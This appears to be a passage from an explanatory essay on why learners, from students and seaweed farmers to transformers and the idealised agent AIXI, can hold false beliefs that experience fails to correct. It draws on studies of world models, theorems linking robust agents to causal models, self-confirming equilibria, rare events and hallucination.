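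The researchers gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a weight that slid along each spoke. The wheel rolled down a sloping track one metre long, and each student had five attempts to place the weights so that it rolled as fast as possible. The wheel gains speed more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass begins in the right place off the axle. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their results.

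The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. Four handovers therefore closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap to the highest possible speed, about 154. Each student also took a ten-question test on which wheels would be faster. Scores were better than guessing but did not improve, averaging 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth. The students could keep whichever arrangement ran fastest, even if they had the wrong explanation for its speed or none at all.

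In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory of the wheel and passed it on. Their wheels improved at a similar rate, and their understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 inherited theories, only 6 covered both the spread of the weights and the centre of mass. Another 15 covered only the spread, 17 only the centre of mass, and 18 neither.

Students who inherited a theory about spread mostly built balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on test questions about spread, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. A theory about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. The theories probably had these effects by narrowing what students tried, since students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding. These comparisons involve small groups, and the researchers describe them as exploratory.

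Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as no understanding. The students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, rather than tinkering at random. So their success depended partly on sound intuitions, even though their explicit theories were mostly incomplete or wrong.

### Taxi directions without a sound map

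AI models can also do well at a task without an accurate picture of what underlies it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn on routes through Manhattan. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the models were not given a map. When a model trained on shortest routes gave directions for new journeys, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

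Legal moves alone are weak evidence that this model had worked out the street map. Vafa and colleagues show why with a variant of the game Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

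The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. Their *compression* test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both, so a model with a sound map should accept the same ones for each. The *distinction* test takes routes that end in different places and checks whether the model can identify continuations that are possible from only one of them. The shortest-route model scored 10 per cent on compression and found 20 per cent of the distinguishing continuations, while a model trained on random wanderings scored 50 per cent and found almost all of them.

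Language models of the time showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it scored just 21 per cent on compression, a measure of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when they allowed the same arrangements.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It contained streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's picture of the city was incoherent.

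They then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The shortest-route model completed 99 per cent of journeys without detours, 66 per cent when the probability was 1 per cent, 6 per cent when it was 10 per cent, and none when it was 50 per cent. The random-walk model still completed 93 per cent of journeys when the probability was 50 per cent, and 51 per cent when it was 75 per cent.

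### A wrong map or a lost driver?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk model had an accurate map but made wrong turns because it lost track of the taxi's location. They looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to particular intersections. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy from this activity when the taxi was there.

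They also checked whether the model uses these patterns. In 200 test cases, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another one near the destination. In 93 per cent of cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from that other intersection. When they inserted patterns for random intersections instead, this happened only 8 per cent of the time.

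According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model goes wrong because thousands of these patterns overlap. When the taxi has been driving for a long time and is still far from its destination, the signal for its current position weakens, and the model may act as if the taxi were somewhere else. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the model's training but 5.4 per cent of the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the correct signal raised the compression score from 52 to 69 per cent and success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent. This supports their explanation, but many failures remained.

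Their defence doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest routes. Applying the same 90 per cent standard, they could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in one such model and 17.1 per cent in another. Vafa and colleagues had decoded the taxi's position correctly in over 90 per cent of examples from these models, but that average can be high even if many rarely visited intersections are hard to identify. The model that produced impressive shortest routes still seems to lack a good map.

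### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Newton's law also solves problems that don't involve ellipses.

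Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new ones almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to do this, but this one predicted forces badly even in our own solar system.

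The researchers next trained the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and didn't depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

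An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a model can predict well with a poor picture of how things work. Vafa and colleagues took a model that predicted moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. Its original training rewarded it for predicting the next move, which it could do without telling all boards apart.

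The orbit result depends partly on how the researchers presented the data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used ordinary coordinates instead and varied how many recent positions a model received. They could read the gravitational force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999) from the internal activity of a model that received only the last two positions. When a model received 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force less precisely (R² of about 0.9).

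In this setup, the model that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions than the more Newtonian model. Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the orbit problem, however. Also, being able to read the force from a model's activity does not prove that the model uses it.

A model that fits ellipses correctly describes the shape of the orbits, since the planets in these simulations do move in ellipses. Lacking a deeper explanation of that motion is different from having a false belief about it. But the force formulas that Vafa and colleagues extracted from the model are false. The model's original training scored only positions, so it could not penalize wrong answers about force.

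### What an adaptable agent has to get right

Two theorems imply that an agent can't succeed across enough different conditions or goals with a badly wrong picture of what matters to its success. But it can succeed at a single task with a false belief. Suppose 20 per cent of a factory's lamps are faulty, and an agent scores a point for each lamp it correctly labels "working" or "faulty" without testing it. Its best policy is to label every lamp "working". It will do this whether it believes that 5, 20 or 40 per cent are faulty, so its policy reveals little about what it believes.

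Now suppose someone breaks a random fraction *q* of the lamps and tells the agent what *q* is. The share of faulty lamps becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2

This reaches one half when *q* is 0.375, so the agent should switch to "faulty" at that point. An agent that thinks 40 per cent of the lamps were originally faulty will switch when *q* is only about 0.17. Only a third of the lamps are faulty then, so by switching it scores a third of a point per lamp instead of two-thirds. To do well at every value of *q*, the agent has to switch at 0.375, and anyone who sees it switch there can work out that the original fault rate was 20 per cent.

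Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a similar result for environments with many causes and effects. In their setup, someone can change any variable in the environment, alone or in random mixtures, and tells the agent about each change. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. If the agent has zero regret after every such change, its choices are enough to reconstruct all the causal relations among the variables that influence its score, including variables it never observes.

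If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate. For small regrets, the possible error in each probability grows in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may omit weak causal links. In the factory, an agent that believes the fault rate is 21 per cent loses at most about 0.013 points per lamp, and one that believes it is 22 per cent loses at most about 0.026.

The proof assumes that each variable has a finite number of possible values and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. It also excludes some finely tuned environments. Finally, it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a forecaster predicts the weather. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this last assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that claims to remove it.

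Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities governing it never change. The agent always sees the current state. It must handle every goal of up to *n* steps, including choices between alternative sequences of steps, and its success rate must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An observer can then use its choices to estimate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

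√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose the agent's world is a door that is either open or shut, and pressing a button opens it half the time. An observer can estimate this probability by giving the agent either-or goals, such as opening the door on more than 40 of the next 100 presses or on 40 at most, and seeing which alternative it pursues. If the agent achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 11 steps, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.24. The margin narrows to about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and about 0.02 for goals of up to 1,001.

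The formula gives no guarantee when *n* is 1. An agent that only wants an immediate result needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to open the door, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent don't usefully narrow the range of possible probabilities.

Both theorems concern the information in an agent's choices. They do not show that the agent stores a separate map or could describe one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that a version of the result holds when the agent sees only part of its environment and chance plays a role.

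### Do the theorems conflict with the experiments?

The experiments don't contradict the theorems, because the agents tested did not have to succeed across a wide enough range of conditions or goals. The students built one kind of wheel for one track. The taxi models had a single destination on each journey, which is a goal with *n* = 1. On a street map, a legal turn always leads to the same place, so *P* is 0 or 1 and the formula allows no error when *n* is at least 2. A model that met the theorem's standard for every two-step goal would therefore have to get every street right.

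The orbit model did not act, and every solar system in its training obeyed the same law of gravity, so it never had to predict what would happen if gravity were stronger or decreased more slowly with distance. Requiring good predictions after such changes would bring it closer to the conditions in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

The taxi results fit the theorems quite well. Random walks cover a greater variety of routes than shortest paths do, and the model trained on them had a better map and handled detours much more successfully. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the training data affected the map's quality more than the model's size or the exact training objective did.

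This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. An AI system as general as the one he has in mind would need a largely accurate picture of the causes that affect its success. But the theorems describe what a successful agent must have learned, and do not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that training can't teach a causal model if the data don't determine the causes, for example when a misleading cue always accompanies the right one.

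### What the theorems leave open

Even an agent that meets these conditions can have false beliefs about things that don't affect its tasks. The labelling agent could be wrong about where the factory sends its faulty lamps, because their destination has no effect on whether a label is correct. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the causes of the agent's score and assumes a fixed scoring rule. If the factory later asks the agent to reduce waste, its mistake about the lamps' destination will start to matter.

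The agent can also be wrong about unlikely events. Suppose pressing the button has a 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming the door. For an agent that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the formula allows an error of about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. The agent could meet this standard and still treat a jam as impossible.

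## When does a false belief prevent its own test?

A false belief prevents its own test when it stops the believer from doing what would disprove it. Suppose a woman gets sick after eating a bad oyster and decides that oysters make her sick. She could test this at a restaurant any evening, but because she believes it, she never does, and she never learns that the problem was that one oyster. A man who wrongly believes that his house cannot flood is in a different position, because the test of his belief depends on the weather rather than on his choices.

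In the rough formula for corrective pressure, the woman's own belief reduces the frequency to zero. A false belief is *self-confirming* when it leads its holder to avoid the observations that would refute it. Even a learner that handles probabilities perfectly can acquire such a belief.

### Two options and an unlucky start

Suppose a learner chooses over and over between two options. The safe option pays one point half the time, and the learner knows this. The risky option pays one point 60 per cent of the time, but the learner doesn't know that. It starts with a *uniform prior*, meaning that it treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures with the risky option, its estimate of the success rate is

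(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The learner takes the risky option as long as this estimate is at least one half. The estimate starts at one half and drops below it the first time failures outnumber successes. The learner then switches to the safe option and never switches back, because the safe option's results give no information about the risky one and the estimate no longer changes.

Call the probability of this outcome *q*. The first try fails with probability 0.4, and the learner quits at once. Otherwise it is one success ahead, and to quit it must first lose that lead and then fall one behind. Each of those drops has probability *q*, so

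*q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The answer is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, because successes are more common than failures, so some learners get ahead and never fall back. Two learners in three therefore settle permanently on the worse option. Most of them do so after a single try, when 40 per cent of all learners quit, believing that the risky option succeeds a third of the time.

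None of the learners that quit has made a mistake in reasoning from the evidence. Yudkowsky's item 21 relies on events contradicting wrong predictions, but a learner that has quit only has to predict the result of the safe option, and it gets that right. Its error loses it an average of a tenth of a point per round, but it never sees those points.

A more optimistic learner does better here. Suppose it starts with a Beta(5,1) prior, which is what the uniform prior becomes after four successes. Its estimate begins at 5/6, and it quits only when failures outnumber successes by five. The chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent.

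Optimism leads to larger losses when the risky option is bad. If the option really succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, both learners would be certain to quit eventually. On average, the first would quit after 5 tries and the optimist after 25. At a tenth of a point per try, they would lose 0.5 and 2.5 points respectively.

### What exploring costs

A learner that never stops exploring eventually corrects its false belief. Suppose it takes the risky option in one round in every 20, whatever it believes. However unlucky its start, its estimate will approach 60 per cent as the tries add up, and it will go back to the better option. But if the risky option pays only 40 per cent of the time, this learner will keep losing 5 points in every 1,000 rounds, even long after it has learned that the option is worse.

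The learner could instead explore less and less often. If it tries the risky option with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, it can expect only 7 or 8 such tries in the first 1,000 rounds and about 14 in the first million, but it never stops exploring. The drawback is delay, since a learner that gives up on the risky option in round 500 has an even chance of not trying it again by round 1,000. These calculations also assume that a bad try loses a point and does no further harm, which isn't true when exploration can destroy the learner.

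The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a learner may stop learning too soon even if it plans ahead and counts the future value of what it learns. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes his model, in which a seller doesn't know how demand depends on price and can choose from a finite set of prices. Even if the seller follows the policy that maximizes long-run profit, with later profits counting for somewhat less than earlier ones, the seller may never learn the truth. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

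The two-option example shows why. Suppose the learner values a point in the next round at 99 per cent of a point now, so that a gain repeated in every later round is worth 99 times the gain itself. After four failures in a row, it estimates the risky option's success rate at 1/6, so trying again means giving up an expected third of a point. Now suppose someone would tell it the true rate after that try. By the learner's own probabilities, knowing the rate would gain it an average of 0.0026 points per round, or about 0.26 points in all, which is less than it would give up by trying again. It would learn far less from a single result, so it is right to stop. Four failures in a row happen to 2.6 per cent of learners, so at least that many will settle on the worse option even though they plan perfectly.

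A seller can also keep selling and learn nothing about demand. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, the probability that a customer buys at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* (steep demand) or 0.8 − 0.3*p* (flat demand). The best price is about 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. At a price of 1, both formulas give a probability of one half, so the seller can't tell from sales at that price which formula is correct.

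Suppose the seller thinks flat demand is twice as likely as steep demand, and charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. That price is exactly 1. Half the customers buy, as both formulas imply, so the seller's probabilities never change. The seller takes in 0.50 per customer, when the right price would bring in 0.53 or 0.54, depending on which formula is true.

This seller has a doubt that sales at that price cannot settle, but never holds a firm false belief. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who avoids such uninformative prices learns the truth exponentially fast. They also give two pricing rules that solve the problem with a small change in behaviour and keep the expected total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers come.

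### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of learning the *hot stove effect*. People and organizations often avoid risky or new alternatives. Denrell and March show that this can come from simply repeating what has worked, although observers usually attribute it to traits such as a dislike of uncertainty. The learner in the two-option example has no dislike of risk, yet two times out of three it ends up refusing a risk worth taking.

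A learner that underrates an option stops choosing it, so it doesn't discover that the option is better than it believed. Overrating is more likely to be corrected, because the learner keeps choosing the option and sees the disappointing results. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a bias towards underestimation remains even if learners choose the seemingly inferior option less often rather than abandoning it. Most Bayesian learners also underestimate an option's value in this setting, so better statistics don't fully remove the bias.

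Slow, imprecise or forgetful learners suffer less from the hot stove effect, because they don't settle so firmly on whatever worked first. But Denrell and March point out that these qualities also make them more likely to persist with options that are bad in both the short and the long run.

### Hammurabi's river

Other people's behaviour can also keep a belief from being tested. In 1993 the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied this with a concept they called *self-confirming equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, everyone does what is best given their own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens as a result. But people may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. A *Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept in game theory, also requires each person to know what would happen if they alone changed their behaviour.

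In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) ask which false beliefs can survive among patient people who learn rationally. Their example is the second law in the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which makes an accused man leap into the river. If he drowns, his accuser takes his house. If he escapes unhurt, the accuser is put to death and the accused takes the accuser's house. The law seems to be based on the belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

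Fudenberg and Levine argue that a society could not replace this complicated procedure, with its accusers and judges, by teaching its children that lightning strikes criminals, because that belief would not last. Young people who are nearly sure of it, but have their lives ahead of them, will find it worthwhile to commit a crime or two to test it. Most will discover that crime doesn't change their chance of being hit, and will keep committing crimes.

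The river is different because the false belief is about what happens to the innocent, and only an accuser can test that. To use invented numbers for the game, suppose anyone who goes into the river has a 50% chance of drowning, guilty or not. Punishment takes away 10 points, a criminal gains 2 from a crime, and an accuser gains 2 from a false accusation.

If accusers name the right man, a crime yields 2 − 5 = −3 points on average, so young criminals learn that crime leaves them worse off and stop. When a crime does happen, the accuser has to name somebody. If he names the guilty man, he loses 5 points on average, since the man survives the river half the time. He believes that the innocent always survive, so he expects naming an innocent man to bring him 2 − 10 = −8 points. The true figure is 2 − 5 = −3, so he would do better to lie.

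An accuser could discover that the belief about the river is false by making a few false accusations. But crimes are so rare that he would wait a very long time for a chance to use what he learned, so even a patient accuser may sensibly never try. One unusual act, a crime, is enough to expose the false belief about lightning, while exposing the one about the river takes a crime followed by a false accusation. *Superstition and Rational Learning* concludes that beliefs of this second kind are more durable.

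The superstition also helps deter crime in the game. If there were no river and accusers faced no punishment, an accuser would gain by lying, whatever he believed. Criminals would then go free, and people would gain from committing crimes.

Fudenberg and Levine don't offer the game as accurate history. Punished players lose points but survive, whereas an accuser under the real law might have died the first time he tested the belief. Their theorem shows only that some starting beliefs lead to a lasting crime-free society, and people may make false accusations for reasons other than curiosity. Still, the example shows that a false belief can persist among patient, rational learners if the chance to test it comes up rarely enough.

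### Rules that are too simple

A person can also leave part of the world untested by grouping things too broadly. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a *learning trap* as a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience, and study one that results from selective attention.

In a simplified version of their task, people decide whether to open parcels that are blue or red and square or round. Opening a blue square parcel loses a point, opening any other gains a point, and leaving a parcel shut gains nothing. After losing points on a few blue squares, someone may decide that blue parcels are bad and open only red ones. Every red parcel then gains a point, which seems to confirm the rule, and the person never opens the blue round parcels that would refute it. If all four kinds are equally common, this person gains an average of 0.5 points per parcel, compared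 with 0.75 for someone who avoids only blue squares.

Most people used both features when they learned the value of every parcel, but most behaved as if a single feature mattered when they learned the value of only the parcels they opened. Rich and Gureckis found that people fell into this trap consistently across a series of experiments, even when the researchers added measures they had predicted would help.

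Later studies have found the same pattern. *The role of attentional processes* reports two eye-tracking experiments with 324 people, who had to learn a rule based on two visual features and ignore a third. In the first experiment, many settled on one feature and so missed rewards. According to Liu et al. (2025), the trap persists even when people have many chances to explore, and people in it often fail to notice when the rewards later change.

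Children seem less vulnerable than adults. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik gave preschoolers, young schoolchildren and adults a task with a learning trap. In all three studies, the children explored more than the adults and learned the task's true structure better. Exploring in a task like this can mean giving up immediate rewards, so the adults' caution may be reasonable if rewards are all they want.

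### Seaweed farmers who had the data

The person who opens only red parcels lacks the evidence that would correct the rule, but seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia could see such evidence every season. They cut pieces called pods from the last harvest, tie them to lines in shallow water, and harvest the new crop about five weeks later. The farmers surveyed in *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) had grown seaweed for an average of 18 years.

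Of the 489 farmers in the survey, 86 per cent could not say how large their pods were, and 87 per cent would not guess what size was best. Nearly all of them could answer similar questions about the distance between their lines. The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. Of these, 65 cut pods as usual, and the team sorted the pods into small, medium and large before planting them. The other 52 planted pods from a range of weights the team chose.

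Pod size mattered a great deal. Judging by the sorting trial, the typical farmer could raise his income by about 7 per cent by switching from his average pod size to the best of the sizes he already cut, and by 23 per cent by switching from his worst. In the trial with chosen weights, the gain over his average size was 38 per cent. These predictions assume steady prices and no other changes in farming, and the researchers did not measure later incomes. Farmers did pay attention to the distance between pods, and 80 per cent of those tested were best off with 15 centimetres, about the distance they already used.

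Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention takes effort. A farmer who thinks pod size probably doesn't matter won't keep track of it, so he can't connect it with his harvests. Because he is careless about size, his pods vary, and he runs an experiment every season without meaning to, but he never looks at the results. In terms of the formula for corrective pressure, the situation arises constantly and the farmer bears the whole loss, but he attributes none of it to his belief. In the model, there is no limit to how large that loss can be, however little effort it would take to notice.

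The farmers helped to run the trials and saw all the raw results, but afterwards their pods had not changed significantly relative to a control group's. The team then gave each farmer a simple table of results from his own plot, with the best method marked, and talked him through it. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by 16 percentage points relative to the control group, and their pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to that group's. Pods had averaged 106 grams before the study.

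The change in pod size is modest and only weakly significant. Farmers whose tables recommended larger pods had also begun using them before they saw the tables, so some may have learned from the trial itself. The difference between before and after farmers saw the tables is statistically stronger, and it suggests that many had lacked a reason to look at pod size.

### An ideal agent that never looks

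Limited attention doesn't fully explain self-confirming beliefs, because an agent with unlimited computing power can have them too. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined such an agent mathematically and called it AIXI, though no real computer could run it. AIXI is a Bayesian learner whose prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because its prior rules out none of these environments, AIXI avoids the flaw of the learners who were certain of a coin's bias.

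The *dogmatic prior* in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* traps the agent anyway, by making it expect disaster if it tries something else. The same fear can keep a gambler at a poor slot machine. The prior can be built around any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. Every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent presses left but never gives reward again once the agent presses right, a state Leike and Hutter call "hell". The dogmatic prior gives each twin a much higher probability than the original.

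Suppose the twin is 99 times as probable as the original, the left button pays 0.3 points per round, and the right button would in fact pay 1. AIXI expects 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 points per round from pressing right, so it presses left. The original and the twin make the same predictions about the left button, so after a million rounds the odds are still 99 to 1. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains, AIXI will abandon the policy only if it expects very little reward from following it, since AIXI then has little to lose.

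The same construction works for good policies and absurd ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* also proves that if AIXI's lifetime is finite, then for every possible policy there is some prior of this broad kind under which AIXI would follow it. We therefore can't predict how well an agent will do just from knowing that it does the best it can by its own beliefs.

Patience helped the young people who doubted the story about lightning because they expected to profit from their discovery for the rest of their lives. But AIXI expects to have nothing left to gain after pressing the wrong button, so a longer future only gives it more to lose. If a programmer forced it to press the right button just once, the point it received would immediately rule out the twin and disprove its belief.

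## What can experience teach about rare or fatal events?

A false belief about a rare event, unlike AIXI's belief about the right button, can survive thousands of fair tests. Suppose a type of machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching fire each time its owner starts it. After 1,000 starts each, about 90 per cent of owners will have had no fire (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90).

A record of 1,000 starts without a fire is evidence against a high fire rate. If the chance of fire were 3 in 1,000 per start, an owner would get such a record only about 5 per cent of the time. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the record therefore shows that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. But that limit is thirty times the true rate of 1 in 10,000, and a clean record is more likely from a machine that can never catch fire than from this one. An owner would need about 30,000 starts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing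 at least one fire.

The unlucky owners make the opposite mistake. About 9 per cent of all owners see exactly one fire in 1,000 starts, which suggests a rate ten times too high. If enough owners pooled their records, they would get the rate about right, although no single record shows it.

### Gambles that people learn by sampling

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people act on small samples. They asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles, with points worth a few cents. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could press each for free, as often as they liked, to see what it paid before choosing one for real.

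In one problem, students chose between a certain 3 points and an 80 per cent chance of 4. Only 36 per cent of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88 per cent of those who sampled the outcomes. In another, 64 per cent of the readers but 12 per cent of the samplers preferred a 2.5 per cent chance of 32 points to a 25 per cent chance of 3. The gap averaged 36 percentage points over the six problems. The samplers chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, while the readers chose as if they were more likely.

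The samplers made a median of only 15 draws per problem, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In one problem, a button had a 10 per cent chance of giving 32 points, and 18 of the 25 students never saw it do so. Unlike the woman who avoids oysters, who stopped sampling after a bad result, these students mostly stopped before the rare outcome had come up.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is an error of judgment. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap, so students may have weighed what they saw sensibly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. In other experiments, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain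 loss at first, but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

If Fox and Hadar are right, the students who never saw the 32 points needed more draws or someone to tell them the odds, and better reasoning would not have helped them.

### Records that only survivors keep

Pooling records stops working when the event kills the people who would have reported it. Imagine 1,000 skaters who each try to cross a lake 20 times, with a 1 in 20 chance of falling through the ice and drowning on each crossing. About 358 of them survive. If only the survivors pool their records, they will count more than 7,000 crossings and no accidents.

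Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that humanity is in a similar position when it estimates the risk of events that could have wiped it out. Their simplest model has a catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that happens in a given period with probability *P* and that humans survive with probability *Q*. Someone who knows only that humans still exist should put the probability that the eruption happened at

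*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 1/11. For example, if eruptions strike 1,000 of 2,000 planets and leave survivors on 100 of those, only 100 of the 1,100 planets that still have inhabitants have an eruption in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from the record, and that the record is worthless for events that nobody could survive. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the range of disasters that observers could not find in their own past. It affects estimates that depend largely on traces left on Earth, such as those for asteroid impacts and very large eruptions.

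The philosopher Teruji Thomas makes the main objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that the calculation gives the record survivors should expect if they already know the true rate. But he says that people who want to infer the rate from the record also have to take their own survival into account, since survival is much more likely where eruptions are rare.

Suppose there are a million calm planets, where the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per period, and a million dangerous ones, where it is 1 in 2. On both kinds, nine eruptions in ten end all life. After 11 periods, about 391,000 calm planets and 1,400 dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Exactly one past eruption appears in the records of 39 per cent of the surviving dangerous planets and 10 per cent of the surviving calm ones, so such a record is evidence of danger, by about 4 to 1. But survival is much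 stronger evidence of calm, by about 280 to 1. Roughly 38,600 calm planets and 540 dangerous ones have inhabitants who find exactly one eruption in 11 periods. Those inhabitants should conclude that the calm rate, which is also the rate in their records, is more likely by about 72 to 1.

Thomas agrees that survivors can mislead when an investigator selects them because they survived. Ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet provide very little evidence about the diet if a researcher went looking for centenarians. If the researcher had chosen ten young people on that diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. He thinks humanity's long history resembles the second case. A Martian who had watched the Earth from a safe distance would take its survival as evidence of low risk, and he argues that humans have essentially the same evidence. He expects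 people to dispute one step in his argument, about how to reason about chances that also affect how many observers exist.

Thomas's argument seems right about estimating a rate, but it does little to help the skaters. Each had a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 crossings on the dangerous ice. Survival is less than three times as likely on perfectly safe ice, so it is only weak evidence that the ice is safe. A skater who wrongly trusts the ice sees nothing to contradict him on any crossing he survives.

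### How hard training pushes on rare events

A language model's training text usually covers far more events than one person could witness. Even so, training puts very little pressure on the probability that the model gives to a rare one. The unit of the loss −ln *p* is the *nat*. A model loses one nat when it gave a probability of 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, to what then happened. If an event's true probability is *p* and the model says *q*, its expected loss per occasion exceeds the lowest possible by

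*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

If the true rate is one in a million and the model estimates one in ten thousand, the penalty is about 0.00009 nats. If the true rate is one in ten thousand and the model estimates one in a million, the penalty is about 0.00036 nats. In the Great Wall example, a model that assigned "yes" a probability of 0.01 would lose an extra 2.6 nats, about 7,000 times the larger of these penalties.

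A model that overestimates the probability of a rare event incurs a tiny extra loss almost every time the event doesn't happen, while a model that underestimates it incurs no extra loss until the event occurs. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 occasions for an event whose true rate is one in ten thousand. Nine times in ten the event never appears, and a model that assigns it a probability of one in a million will then have a lower loss than a model that assigns the true rate. Gradient descent therefore moves the model towards the underestimate until an example appears, which adds about 4.6 nats of extra loss at once.

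The training loss also doesn't depend on the stakes. If reactor accidents and an unusual spelling are equally rare in the text, underestimating the probability of an accident by a factor of a hundred adds as much to the loss as underestimating that of the spelling by the same factor.

### Facts that appear only once

Hardly anyone writes about some facts, so they rarely appear in the text that language models are trained on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, link these rare facts to *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

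Kalai and his colleagues have a result about *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern, so knowing everyone else's birthday doesn't help predict Kalai's. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model that has only learned to predict text to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

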